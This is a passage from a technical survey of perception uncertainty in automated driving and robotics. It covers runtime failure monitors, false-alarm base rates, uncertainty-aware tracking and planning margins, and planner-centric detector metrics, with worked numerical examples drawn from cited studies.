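If a detector makes 800 correct detections and 100 false ones and misses 200 objects, losing 5 per cent of the correct detections is worthwhile only if the software removes at least 0.05 × 1,100 = 55 of the false ones. Removing boxes never finds a new object, so recall can only fall. A budget of 1 per cent for missed objects would therefore be misleading here, because it would limit the new losses to 8 objects, on top of the 200 that the detector had already missed.

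A budget still treats all missed objects alike. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, weight each object by how likely it is to affect the drive. The weight depends on the object's distance, how close it will come to the car if both keep their current velocities, and how long that will take. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and 6 metres to the side walks towards its path at 1.5 m/s. In 3 seconds, the pedestrian will be about 1.5 metres from the car. A van 10 metres ahead, driving 5 m/s faster than the car, will never get any closer.

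If a detector finds the van but misses the pedestrian, ordinary recall is 50 per cent. With weights of 0.9 for the pedestrian and 0.1 for the van, weighted recall is 10 per cent. Ceccarelli and Montecchi weight precision similarly, so that a false detection in the car's path counts for more than one on the pavement, and combine weighted precision and recall into a critical average precision. They tested nine 3D detectors on nuScenes, and in several settings the detector with the best ordinary score did not have the best weighted score.

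The ranking depends on the limits that testers choose for distance and time, so they need to fix these before they see the results. The assumption of constant velocity can also give an object too little weight. The van in the example is pulling away, so its motion adds little to its weight, but it would quickly become a hazard if it braked hard.

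## Raising an alarm when perception is failing

Engineers need labelled recordings to check a detector's uncertainty estimates. A vehicle on the road has no labels, so a runtime monitor has to detect perception failures without correct answers to compare against. It usually calculates a score for each frame and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. The alarm is useful only if it is usually right and leaves enough time to respond.

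### What a monitor can detect

Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman review this field, which researchers often call introspection, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*. A monitor can use raw sensor data, the detector's internal features or output, or a combination of these. The table groups monitors by the evidence they use.

| Monitor | When it raises an alarm | Errors it can detect | Errors it cannot detect |
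|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the detector's uncertainty | Scores are low, variances are large or an ensemble disagrees | Doubtful labels and badly placed boxes | Confident errors, and objects without a box |
| Second network trained on the detector's errors | The data resemble data on which the detector failed before | Missed objects and confident errors of familiar kinds | New kinds of failure |
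| Measure of unusual or degraded input | The image's features are far from those of normal images | Effects of fog, blur and noise, even with no detections | Failures in clear, ordinary images |
| Consistency check | Two frames, sensors or programs give conflicting results | Flicker, and objects that only one source reports | Errors that both sources share |

### Thresholds on uncertainty

An alarm based on confidence scores needs no extra network, but it can do worse than guessing at detecting missed objects. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested one on CenterPoint, a lidar detector. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Of 6,019 test frames, 918 were errors. The monitor treated a frame as more suspicious when its highest confidence score was lower. It ranked a random error frame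 as more suspicious than a random error-free frame only 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The likely reason is that crowded frames contain more objects to miss and also more chances of a high score.

Uncertainty predicted failures much better in a simulator study of cars leaving the road. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, monitored a network that steers directly from camera images, with no object detector. They measured uncertainty as the spread of steering angles across repeated runs with dropout or across the members of an ensemble. They trained the network in sunshine and tested it in rain, snow, fog and darkness, and also tested deliberately flawed versions in good weather. The car left the track 265 times across these tests.

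To set the alarm limit, Grewal and colleagues recorded the uncertainty during normal driving and took the highest value in each short time window. They fitted a probability distribution to these values and chose a limit that only a small share of normal windows should exceed, such as 1 in 1,000 for the ensembles. The table shows how many failures each monitor predicted at three warning times, averaged over the three groups of tests. It includes SelfOracle, an older monitor that compresses and reconstructs each image and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of unfamiliar input.

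| Monitor | Predicted 1 s ahead | Predicted 2 s ahead | Predicted 3 s ahead | Share of alarms that were correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

Grewal and colleagues' claim that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms holds for the 50-network ensemble one and two seconds ahead, but in the most extreme weather only 42 per cent of the five-network ensemble's alarms were correct. The task was also limited to staying in lane on a closed track. Five networks can agree on a steering angle even if none of them has detected a pedestrian, so the results are weak evidence that ensembles can warn of missed objects.

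### Learning from past failures

A second network can learn which inputs make perception fail if engineers can identify the failures in its training data. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, did this for a small drone that flew through dense forest using a single forward-facing camera. During data-collection flights, they added a stereo camera and treated its distance measurements as correct. Software could then calculate how often the single-camera system had correctly judged the drone's possible flight paths to be clear or blocked. The second network learned from 50,000 images, without any labeling by hand, to predict failures from the image and the motion between frames.

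When the failure score rose above 0.5 in flight, the drone abandoned its plan and moved without rotating until the score improved, for up to three seconds. Daftry and colleagues chose this manoeuvre because sudden rotation and bad exposure were known to disrupt the single-camera system. At 1.5 m/s, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to intervene. The monitor helped most among dense trees. It was also better at identifying bad depth estimates than the variance of those estimates, and its advantage was greatest with the least accurate depth software.

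*IVOA* (2019) applied introspection to obstacle avoidance on ground robots. For cars, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) trained classifiers on disengagements, the moments in test drives when the automation switched itself off or the safety driver took over. Test drives produce these examples with little extra work. A combination of three classifiers used camera images, planned paths and the car's motion to predict more than 86 per cent of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-positive rate below 15 per cent. That rate is still high for everyday use, because at 15 per cent a monitor that made a judgement every ten seconds would give a false alarm about once a minute. The training data also leave out any failure that neither the car nor the safety driver detected.

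Other monitors predict missed objects directly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the internal features of YOLOv8 with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. Two encoders convert each set of features into a direction in a 64-dimensional space. Training moves the two directions together for images in which YOLOv8 found every person, and apart for images in which it missed someone. The monitor raises an alarm when the angle between the directions is too large. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so meaningless features should trigger the alarm by default.

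With the limit set for 5 per cent false alarms, YOLOv8 found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3 per cent in all images. The rate was higher because the monitor rejected images in which YOLOv8 was likely to miss someone, not because it found any of the missing people. A car would still have to deal with the rejected scenes. In the accepted images of rain, snow and fog, YOLOv8 found 71.4 per cent of the people, so it missed more than a quarter of them in scenes that the monitor had passed as safe.

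For lidar, Yatbaz and colleagues reduce each channel of CenterPoint's early features to five statistics, such as its average and maximum, and feed the statistics from four frames to a small network. The network ranked a random error frame above a random good one 70.4 per cent of the time, compared with 68.6 per cent for a version that used one frame. To catch 95 per cent of the error frames, it also had to flag 75.9 per cent of the good ones. About 18 per cent of the flagged frames would then be errors, compared with 15 per cent of all frames. The monitor also does not locate the missed object. On these figures it is too inaccurate to use alone, and Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a lightweight addition to other evidence.

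### Recognising a degraded image

A monitor can also check the image instead of the detections, which may vanish in fog or blur. Becker and colleagues measure how far the image has departed from normal conditions. They attach a small network to the detector's features and train it on clean photographs that software has damaged with random combinations of blur, noise, compression and other faults. The network learns to ignore the content of the scene because it is trained to produce similar outputs for different photographs with the same damage, and dissimilar outputs for similar photographs with different damage.

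The average output for clean images serves as a reference. At run time, the monitor calculates

degradation score = 1 − cosine of the angle between the image's output and the reference.

Engineers use clean images to set the alarm limit, for example at the score that 5 per cent of them exceed. Training the monitor requires no examples of detector failures. The monitor added 0.67 milliseconds to the 4.87 milliseconds that YOLOv10 took on a desktop graphics card.

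The table compares this monitor with the confidence scores of a RetinaNet detector on COCO photographs damaged in various ways. The ranking figure is the chance that a randomly chosen damaged image is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

| Measure | Confidence score, mildest damage | Confidence score, worst damage | Degradation score, mildest damage | Degradation score, worst damage |
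|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking | 52.9% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 97.1% |
| Damaged images missed at 5% false alarms | 90.0% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 8.8% |

Catching 95 per cent of the mildly damaged images would have meant flagging 57 per cent of the clean ones. But mild damage often does little harm to detection, so missing some of those images may not matter.

In real heavy snow, rain and dense fog, the ranking figure ranged from 64 to 97 per cent, depending on the recordings and whether training included simulated weather. In light snow, the version trained without simulated weather scored 51 per cent, no better than guessing, while the version trained with it scored 81 per cent. Artificial darkening went undetected at four of the five severity levels, which is worrying for cars that drive at dusk.

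Becker and colleagues tested whether the damage their monitor recognised most easily also hurt the detector most. Across 120 combinations of damage and severity, the rank correlation between ease of recognition and loss of average precision (AP) was 0.85. The monitor therefore gives a reasonable indication of which conditions are dangerous, but it does not predict whether the detector has failed on a particular frame. For example, a sharp daytime photograph of a mattress would not raise an alarm, even if the detector missed the mattress. Changing the camera may also require a new alarm limit.

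### Checking for contradictions

If a tracker has followed a pedestrian for two seconds and the detector then finds nothing where she should be, it is more likely that the detector missed her than that she disappeared. Kuhn describes work by Ramanagopal and colleagues that looked for such conflicts between detector and tracker, and between the two cameras of a stereo pair. He also describes a study in which Fridman and colleagues ran a separately trained steering network alongside Tesla's Autopilot. When the two steering angles differed by more than a set amount, the researchers predicted five seconds ahead that Autopilot would disengage, and they were right 90 per cent of the time.

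These checks work only if at least one source is right. If the detector has never found an object, there is no track to contradict, and a camera and a lidar can both miss a glass door.

A contradiction within a single frame can also reveal an error. In Chan's method for robots that handle known objects, a network marks fixed points on the object, such as its corners, and software calculates the object's position and orientation from them. The software then projects the same points from a 3D model of the object onto the image. If the network has placed a corner where a rigid object of that shape could not have one, the two sets of points will not match. A simple classifier that used the distances between them recognised wrong orientations better than methods based on the network's confidence in each point. The method needs an accurate 3D model, so it suits machine parts better than pedestrians.

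### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous failures are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is a dangerous failure, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A million frames contain 100 failures, of which it catches 95. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 good frames, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

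95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94 per cent.

At 10 frames a second, the monitor checks 600 frames a minute and gives about 6 false alarms. A better detection rate hardly helps, because catching all 100 failures would only raise the share of real alarms to 0.99 per cent. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| False-alarm rate per frame | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
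| 1% | 0.94% | 360 |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 36 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 3.6 |

The good results in the simulator study depended on a high rate of failure. Grewal and colleagues recorded more than 250 failures in just over 70 simulations, many of which lasted only a single lap. If 1 in 1,000 one-second windows exceeded the alarm limit in good weather, that limit alone would cause 3.6 false alarms an hour, while an ordinary driver might go for months without a real failure.

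An alarm threshold chosen on one set of data may give a different false-alarm rate on another. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots whose networks convert images and instructions directly into movements. One monitor, tuned for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, had a rate of 26.5 per cent in the test.

### Averaging over frames

Averaging the monitor's score over several frames reduces random errors. If each frame's score has variance σ² and any two frames have correlation ρ, the average of n frames has variance

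σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the frames are independent, ρ is 0 and ten frames cut the variance to a tenth of its original value. If ρ is 0.8, ten frames cut it only to 0.82 of its original value, and no number of frames could bring it below 0.8 of that value.

The next table applies this to the monitor in the example above. It assumes that the scores are Gaussian, with the same spread for good and failing frames. The alarm limit is always set so that the monitor catches 95 per cent of failures once the average contains only failing frames. The delay is the time the average takes to fill with failing frames at 10 frames a second.

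| Frames averaged | False-alarm rate, independent frames | False-alarm rate, correlation of 0.8 | Delay | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | none | 0 m |
| 4 | below 1 in a billion | 0.39% | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| 10 | practically zero | 0.31% | 0.9 s | 18 m |

Like missed detections, a monitor's mistakes tend to occur in consecutive frames, because the same low sun or wet lens is still there a tenth of a second later. An average of six false alarms a minute may therefore mean one burst of 60 frames every ten minutes. Averaging does not remove a burst that long, and a car that reacted to it would brake for six seconds.

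The lidar results of Yatbaz and colleagues fit this pattern. In one version of their monitor, using two frames instead of one raised the ranking figure from 67.9 to 69.4 per cent. Using eight frames, which covered 3.5 seconds, added only another 0.3 points. Longer averages are more useful for fog, which lasts for minutes, than for a pedestrian who may be in the car's path within two seconds.

### Is there time to respond?

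After an alarm, the vehicle can slow down, stop or hand control to a person. Yatbaz and colleagues distinguish cars that have a driver in reserve, who can take over, from more automated ones that have to bring themselves to a safe state. These are the times and distances for a car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), if it responds at once:

| Response | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to 10 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² | 3.3 s | 50 m |
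| Stop, braking at 3 m/s² | 6.7 s | 67 m |
| Stop, braking at 7 m/s² | 2.9 s | 29 m |
| Hand over to a driver who needs 7 s | 7 s | 140 m |
| Hand over to a driver who needs 30 s | 30 s | 600 m |

A driver who has not been watching the road can need up to half a minute to regain control, according to Kuhn, so even Kuhn's seven-second warning would be too short for such a driver. The simulator study gave three-second warnings at 30 mph. At that speed, a car takes 1.9 seconds to stop when braking at 7 m/s² and 4.5 seconds at 3 m/s², so three seconds would allow hard braking but not a gentle stop or a handover. The driver also has to notice the alarm, which is why NHTSA asked Tesla about the missing chime in its degradation warning.

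Standard accuracy figures do not measure whether an alarm comes in time. In *RESCUE*, one monitor raised an alarm only after a robot had stopped making progress, when stopping the robot could do little good. For one of the robot networks, an alarm at a random moment came too late to be useful in about 73 per cent of the failures that were recoverable at some stage. Another monitor had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3 per cent, yet acting on its alarms was estimated to do more harm than good.

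An early alarm is also of no use if the response fails. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a monitor that predicts when a car will be unable to complete its route. Late or absent detection contributed to only 30 per cent of the remaining failures. Most happened after the backup controller had taken over, because it could not always recover in dense traffic or on a tightly constrained route.

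The best response to an alarm depends partly on how much harm a false one would do. Daftry and colleagues' drone lost at most a few seconds of slow flight to a false alarm, so it could react often. A car that brakes hard on a busy road for no reason may cause a crash, and Uber suppressed braking for a second to avoid this. Slowing from 20 to 18 m/s does little harm if the alarm is false, and if it is real, it shortens the stopping distance from 29 metres to 23 when braking at 7 m/s².

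## Tracking, planning and braking with uncertain detections

An alarm covers a whole frame, but a frame usually contains some objects that the detector has located well and others it has barely detected. If the detector outputs a variance for each box and calibrated class probabilities, later components can respond to each object according to how uncertain its detection is. This works only if the software passes those numbers on instead of discarding them at the detection threshold.

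### How a tracker weighs a detection

Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of each object's position and velocity, with variances for both. Between frames, the filter moves the object forward at its estimated velocity and enlarges the variances, because the object may have turned or changed speed. When a detection arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it. In one dimension,

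gain = predicted variance / (predicted variance + detection variance)

new position = predicted position + gain × (detected position − predicted position).

Suppose the filter predicts a pedestrian at 20 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the detector measures her at 22 metres. If the detection has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the gain is 0.8 and the new estimate is 21.6 metres. If the detection's standard deviation is 2 metres instead, the gain is 0.2 and the estimate moves only to 20.4 metres.

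The tracker uses the same variances to decide whether a detection belongs to an existing track. It divides the distance between the detection and the track's predicted position by their combined standard deviation, and rejects the match if the result is too large, for example above 3. Suppose a detection is 4 metres from the prediction, and the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the detection's standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the result is 3.6 and the match is rejected. If it is 2 metres, the result is 1.8 and the match is accepted. An overconfident detector can therefore split one pedestrian into two tracks and lose the estimate of her speed. In Tempe, the same thing happened when the pedestrian's label changed.

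Many trackers assume the same variance for every detection. *Deep LG-Track* (2025) adjusts it based on the detector's confidence, and *CANMOT* (2026) uses separate values for each class and each direction relative to the object.

*CalibTrack* (Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian, 2026) tested whether learned variances improve tracking. A small network predicted the position uncertainty of each detection from ten features, such as estimated depth, box shape and confidence. The experiments changed only the variances, using three trackers and two collections of pedestrian scenes filmed by six or seven cameras. In simulated bad weather, image noise and camera failures, the learned variances gave better tracking on average than variances scaled by confidence. Compared with a hand-designed formula based on depth, they did better or worse depending on the tracker and the measure, even though the formula's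 variances were about five to nine times too large. The tests also provide little evidence about unexpected weather, because the detectors had been trained on images with the same kinds of damage.

Roberts and colleagues treat errors shared by all cameras separately from each camera's own errors. If seven cameras each have an independent error of 0.4 metres and share a calibration error of 0.3 metres, combining their position estimates leaves an error of 0.34 metres. Software that treated all of the error as independent would calculate 0.19 metres and so underestimate the uncertainty in the position.

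### Keeping several possibilities open

A tracker can also store a probability for each class and update it with every frame, instead of replacing the label. Suppose a track starts with equal probabilities for pedestrian and cyclist, and three frames each favour pedestrian by 0.6 to 0.4. If the frames are independent, the probability of a pedestrian rises to 77 per cent. A fourth frame that favours cyclist by the same amount lowers it to 69 per cent, and the track still keeps its earlier positions.

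Weak detections can add up in the same way. If a faint box appears in 30 per cent of frames with a pedestrian and 3 per cent of frames without one, each box multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by ten. If the probability starts at 1 per cent, one box raises it to 9 per cent and three in a row raise it to 91 per cent. But if a single shadow caused all three boxes, they provide little more evidence than one, and the probability is still close to 9 per cent.

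The forecast has to carry both kinds of doubt. Position uncertainty grows with time t roughly as

√(position variance + velocity variance × t²).

If the standard deviation is 0.4 metres for an object's estimated position and 0.5 metres per second for its estimated velocity, the standard deviation of its predicted position after 3 seconds is 1.55 metres, nearly all of it from the velocity error. When an object's class or intention is uncertain, each possibility needs a separate forecast, because an average of the forecasts can describe something that will not happen. For example, if a pedestrian will either wait at the kerb or cross the road, the average could place them halfway across, where they are unlikely to stop.

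A planner that receives both forecasts can delay its decision and still be able to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a pedestrian 45 metres ahead. Braking at 3 m/s² takes 37.5 metres, and braking at 7 m/s² takes 16 metres. The car can therefore wait half a second and still stop gently, or 1.9 seconds and still stop by braking hard. If it slows slightly at once, it has more time to see whether she steps out, and it loses little if she does not.

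### Widening obstacles

Planners can limit the probability of a collision directly, but checking every possible position of every object takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut is to widen each obstacle by a margin and plan as though its widened shape were exact. If the position error is Gaussian and the allowed risk on one side is 1 per cent, the margin is 2.33 standard deviations.

For example, a vehicle 1.9 metres wide cannot pass through a 3.4-metre gap between two parked cars if the position error is 0.4 metres, because a margin of 0.93 metres on each side leaves only 1.54 metres. If the error is 0.2 metres, the margins are small enough for the vehicle to pass.

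| Position error | Permitted risk on each side | Margin on each side | Width left | Can the vehicle pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 1% | 0.93 m | 1.54 m | No |
| 0.4 m | 5% | 0.66 m | 2.08 m | Yes |
| 0.2 m | 1% | 0.47 m | 2.47 m | Yes |
| 0.2 m | 0.1% | 0.62 m | 2.16 m | Yes |
| 0.2 m | 1 in a million | 0.95 m | 1.50 m | No |

If the error is 0.4 metres, rejecting the gap is correct, because driving through the middle would carry about a 3 per cent collision risk on each side. If the error is 0.2 metres but the detector reports 0.4, the vehicle rejects a gap where its total collision risk is less than 1 in 5,000. Overestimating uncertainty can therefore cause poor driving decisions, even though it seems like the safe mistake.

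A risk of 1 per cent per gap would be far too high for a car that passes hundreds of parked vehicles a day. For a risk of one in a million, the margin depends on the extreme tail of the Gaussian, and engineers have almost no data to check whether that tail is accurate. A conformal margin at that level would need at least 999,999 recorded errors.

Moving objects make the problem worse. With the forecast error of 1.55 metres after 3 seconds, a 1 per cent margin is 3.6 metres, so a robot passing between two people would need a gap 7.2 metres wider than itself. If no path satisfies the limits, the robot can only stand still, and it may then never get a better view. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

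*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from CARLA, the driving simulator also used in the NIST tests. The detector could not identify a doghouse or a slow-moving pickup truck at a crossroads, and a planner that relied only on the car's own cautious perception failed every time near the turn.

One remedy is to move slowly and replan often. The forecast error after half a second is only 0.47 metres, and detections usually become more precise as the robot gets closer to an object. The robot must still be able to stop within the space it has already found to be clear.

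### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction can use a detector's past errors to widen its boxes, and it can also set how much clearance a robot keeps from people. Engineers compare forecasts with where people actually went in held-out recordings, then choose a radius that covers, for example, 95 per cent of the errors. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites several systems that build such regions around other agents' predicted positions and steer the robot around them.

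A fixed radius becomes unreliable when people react to the robot. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that people move differently when the robot changes its plan, so the recorded errors no longer represent the situation and the guarantee fails. Its method simulates people's responses to each plan, recalculates the radius and revises the plan. The value of the resulting guarantee depends on how closely the simulated responses match real ones.

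As with boxes, a single margin can be far too wide in easy situations. If a robot's position error can reach 1.5 metres at long range but only 0.2 metres close to a doorway, a margin based on the larger error could keep the robot from entering. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the error bound vary with the robot's state, such as its position. Software combines these bounds with equations for the robot's motion to calculate every state the robot could reach. If none of these states is a collision, the planned motion is safe at the chosen level of confidence. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) instead trains a model to produce narrow intervals in simple cases and wide ones in difficult cases, though its guarantee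 still assumes that the cases are exchangeable.

### Ten misses in a row

Widening an object's bounding box to allow for uncertainty does not help if the detector misses the object entirely. Engineers often rely on the detector to find a missed object in the next frame. If it misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if the misses all have the same cause, such as dark clothing, the chance can be as high as 10 per cent.

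A small group of hard-to-see pedestrians can account for almost all long runs of missed detections. If the detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in 95 per cent of frames and the others in 8.3 per cent, the overall miss rate is still 10 per cent. But the chance of ten misses in a row is 1.2 per cent, more than 100 million times what it would be if misses were independent from frame to frame.

Trackers add to this risk when they delete old tracks. *Distributed Kalman--Consensus Filtering with Adaptive Uncertainty Weighting for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes a tracker for groups of mobile robots that continues an unmatched track with growing uncertainty, then deletes it after several consecutive misses. This removes tracks of objects that aren't there, but also the track of a real person who has stood behind a pillar for too long.

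Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, address correlated misses in CORE, a framework for robots that enter places without a map or a list of safety rules. A vision-language model generates rules from the camera image, such as avoiding the area around a wet-floor sign. Other software marks that area on a map, and a controller changes the robot's commands as little as possible to keep the robot out of it.

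CORE's guarantee reserves part of the permitted risk for surroundings in which the model cannot detect the hazard, however many images it processes. For all other surroundings, CORE assumes a detection rate below the measured one to allow for some remaining correlation. It then calculates how many images the robot needs before reaching the hazard, which limits the robot's speed.

The robot moves at 0.35 metres per second and the model takes about 3 seconds per answer, so 4 metres of clear space allows three chances to detect a hazard. The model identified unsafe regions correctly 85 per cent of the time on test images, but Ravichandran and colleagues used a cautious figure of 75 per cent. If misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.25³, or 1.6 per cent. Their full calculation, which also accounts for late detections, guarantees that at least 90 per cent of trips are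 safe.

The 90 per cent guarantee does not include the protection against shared causes of failure. The main text reserves a third of the risk for these causes, but the appendix sets that share to zero when calculating the guarantee. If all the failures came from surroundings that the model cannot handle, the guarantee would fall to 75 per cent, and driving more slowly would not raise it. The calculation also counts chances to detect the hazard at about 4, 2.7 and 1.3 metres, although the robot's software discards measurements closer than 3 metres.

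CORE kept the robot safe in 28 of 30 simulated runs in which the original commands led towards a hazard. Ordinary obstacle avoidance kept it safe in none of them, because the hazards were areas such as the space between traffic cones. With a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 such runs. Ravichandran and colleagues present the simulated result as support for the 90 per cent guarantee, but 28 successes in 30 are compatible with a true success rate of about 78 to 99 per cent. In one failed run, the model listed a trash can and a table but left out a clearly visible wet-floor sign.

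### Robots that slow down when uncertain

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, gave an early demonstration of a robot that adjusts its speed to its uncertainty. Their networks took a small camera image and a possible sequence of movements, and predicted the probability of a collision. They trained several networks on different random samples of the data and ran them with dropout, then calculated

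cautious collision probability = sigmoid(average logit + λ × standard deviation of the logits),

where λ sets the degree of caution. The planner multiplied this probability by the square of the speed to get the cost of a collision.

An average logit of −3 gives an ordinary collision probability of 4.7 per cent. With a standard deviation of 2 and λ set to 1, the cautious probability is 27 per cent, and the robot would have to slow to 42 per cent of its original speed to keep the collision cost the same. Kahn and colleagues measured the spread before applying the sigmoid because the sigmoid flattens differences near 0 and 1, which would hide disagreement between confident networks.

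The first test used a simulated drone that had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 m/s. As λ increased, the drone crashed at lower speeds during training, but too much caution also kept it from learning to fly at the target speed. Replacing the uncertainty estimate with a constant tested whether the estimate itself mattered. Small constants did not make training safer, and a large one made the drone safer but much too slow. The benefit therefore came from slowing down where uncertainty was high.

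A real drone with a target speed of 1.6 m/s also crashed less often when its planner used the uncertainty, but it took longer to approach that speed. With the uncertainty term, a model car had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s and drove about as fast as without it, but the car was tested in only two repetitions on a simple obstacle course. Kahn and colleagues warned that overestimated uncertainty would leave a robot "perpetually scared", and suggested this as one explanation for the real drone's slow progress.

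In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017), Richter and Roy doubted that ensembles and dropout would give reliable uncertainty estimates for images very different from the training data. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to recognise unfamiliar scenes. Their robot followed its learned navigation network in familiar places, where it drove 50 per cent faster than with a cautious standard method. It switched to the cautious method in unfamiliar places and collected images there for further training. This approach needs a fallback that is safe everywhere, which is easier to provide for a slow indoor robot than for a car on a motorway.

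*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) extended Kahn and colleagues' approach to handle moving people. In simulation, its robot navigated more safely than a version that ignored uncertainty when pedestrians behaved in unfamiliar ways.

### Does the uncertainty change the plan?

A car's detection of an object in a side street can be very uncertain even when the car has only one sensible path. Some researchers therefore argue that perception errors and uncertainty matter only to the extent that they affect the plan.

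Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, turned this argument into a test for detectors. They trained a neural planner on recorded drives to predict where a car would be over the next few seconds. The planner runs once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and each run gives a probability for every position on a grid. For each future moment, the difference is

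sum over positions of P × ln(P / Q),

where P is the probability with the true objects and Q the probability with the detected ones. Adding these differences gives the planning KL-divergence (PKL), which is zero when the detector is perfect.

In a simplified case, a planner given the true objects assigns a probability of 0.9 to "continue" and 0.1 to "stop". If a false detection in front of the car changes these to 0.2 and 0.8, the KL divergence between the original and changed probabilities is 1.15. If the detector misses a car far behind and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is only 0.002. Average precision (AP) could count both mistakes equally.

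Philion and colleagues showed people pairs of detection errors that PKL and the standard nuScenes score ranked in opposite orders of danger. In 79 per cent of 730 responses, people chose the error that PKL ranked as more dangerous. Some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task, and agreement with untrained viewers is not evidence of fewer crashes.

PKL also reflects the planner's faults. If a planner ignores pedestrians on the pavement, missing them does not worsen the detector's score. One of the best-scoring scenes contained several falsely detected pedestrians, which did not affect a car waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues therefore advised against using PKL alone. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) adds that such scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

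*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tests how well different measures of detector quality predict driving performance. The researchers put 16 lidar detectors into the same driving system in CARLA and compared each detector's scores with its driving results. The table shows the strength of the correlations, where 1 is perfect.

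| Measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision (AP) | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Shift in the end point of the path | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The two planner-based measures in the last rows predicted collisions less well than ordinary AP, possibly because they measure only the size of a shift. A metre towards a pedestrian counts the same as a metre away from her. Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL and used only one planner. AP with more weight on nearby objects correlated most strongly with collisions, at 0.96, which suggests that a simple measure of relevance can work well.

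### SIGMA and the value of a second opinion

Chen and colleagues apply the same argument while the car is driving. Their system, SIGMA, decides when a car should send its images to a large vision-language model in the cloud, which recognises more objects but takes time to answer. The car's planner first calculates the cost of a cautious plan with widened obstacles. SIGMA then samples other positions that the obstacles could have, plans again for each and calculates

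expected planning gain = average of (cautious cost − cost in sampled scene) / cautious cost.

If the planner assigns the cautious plan a cost of 100, and half of the sampled scenes allow a direct route with a cost of 60, the gain is 0.2. If the uncertain object is in a side street, the cost is the same in every scene, so the gain is zero however large the variance. The car contacts the cloud only if the gain outweighs the cost and delay of doing so, and if the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

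In CARLA, Chen and colleagues compared SIGMA with a car that used only its own perception and with one that contacted the cloud at fixed intervals. These are the average times to finish a route of about 110 metres, from 30 runs each:

| Unknown objects on the route | Own perception only | Cloud at fixed intervals | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 s | 42.3 s | 43.0 s |
| 1 | 48.1 s | 44.0 s | 44.9 s |
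| 2 | 55.4 s | 47.6 s | 45.4 s |

SIGMA had the shortest average time only with two unknown objects, and the averages exclude failed runs. Its success rate stayed close to 100 per cent, more than 6 per cent above the next-best method's. At the crossroads where the car failed with its own perception alone, SIGMA finished in 17.3 seconds and the fixed-interval method in 23.4. SIGMA was faster there because the cloud model's guidance led the car to overtake the pickup truck.

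In another test at a higher speed, SIGMA contacted the cloud twice and finished in 22.4 seconds, compared with four times and 24.1 seconds when contacting it every 5 seconds. Changing that fixed interval to 5.5 seconds cut the 24.1 seconds to 23.5, so part of the difference came from the timing of a few requests.

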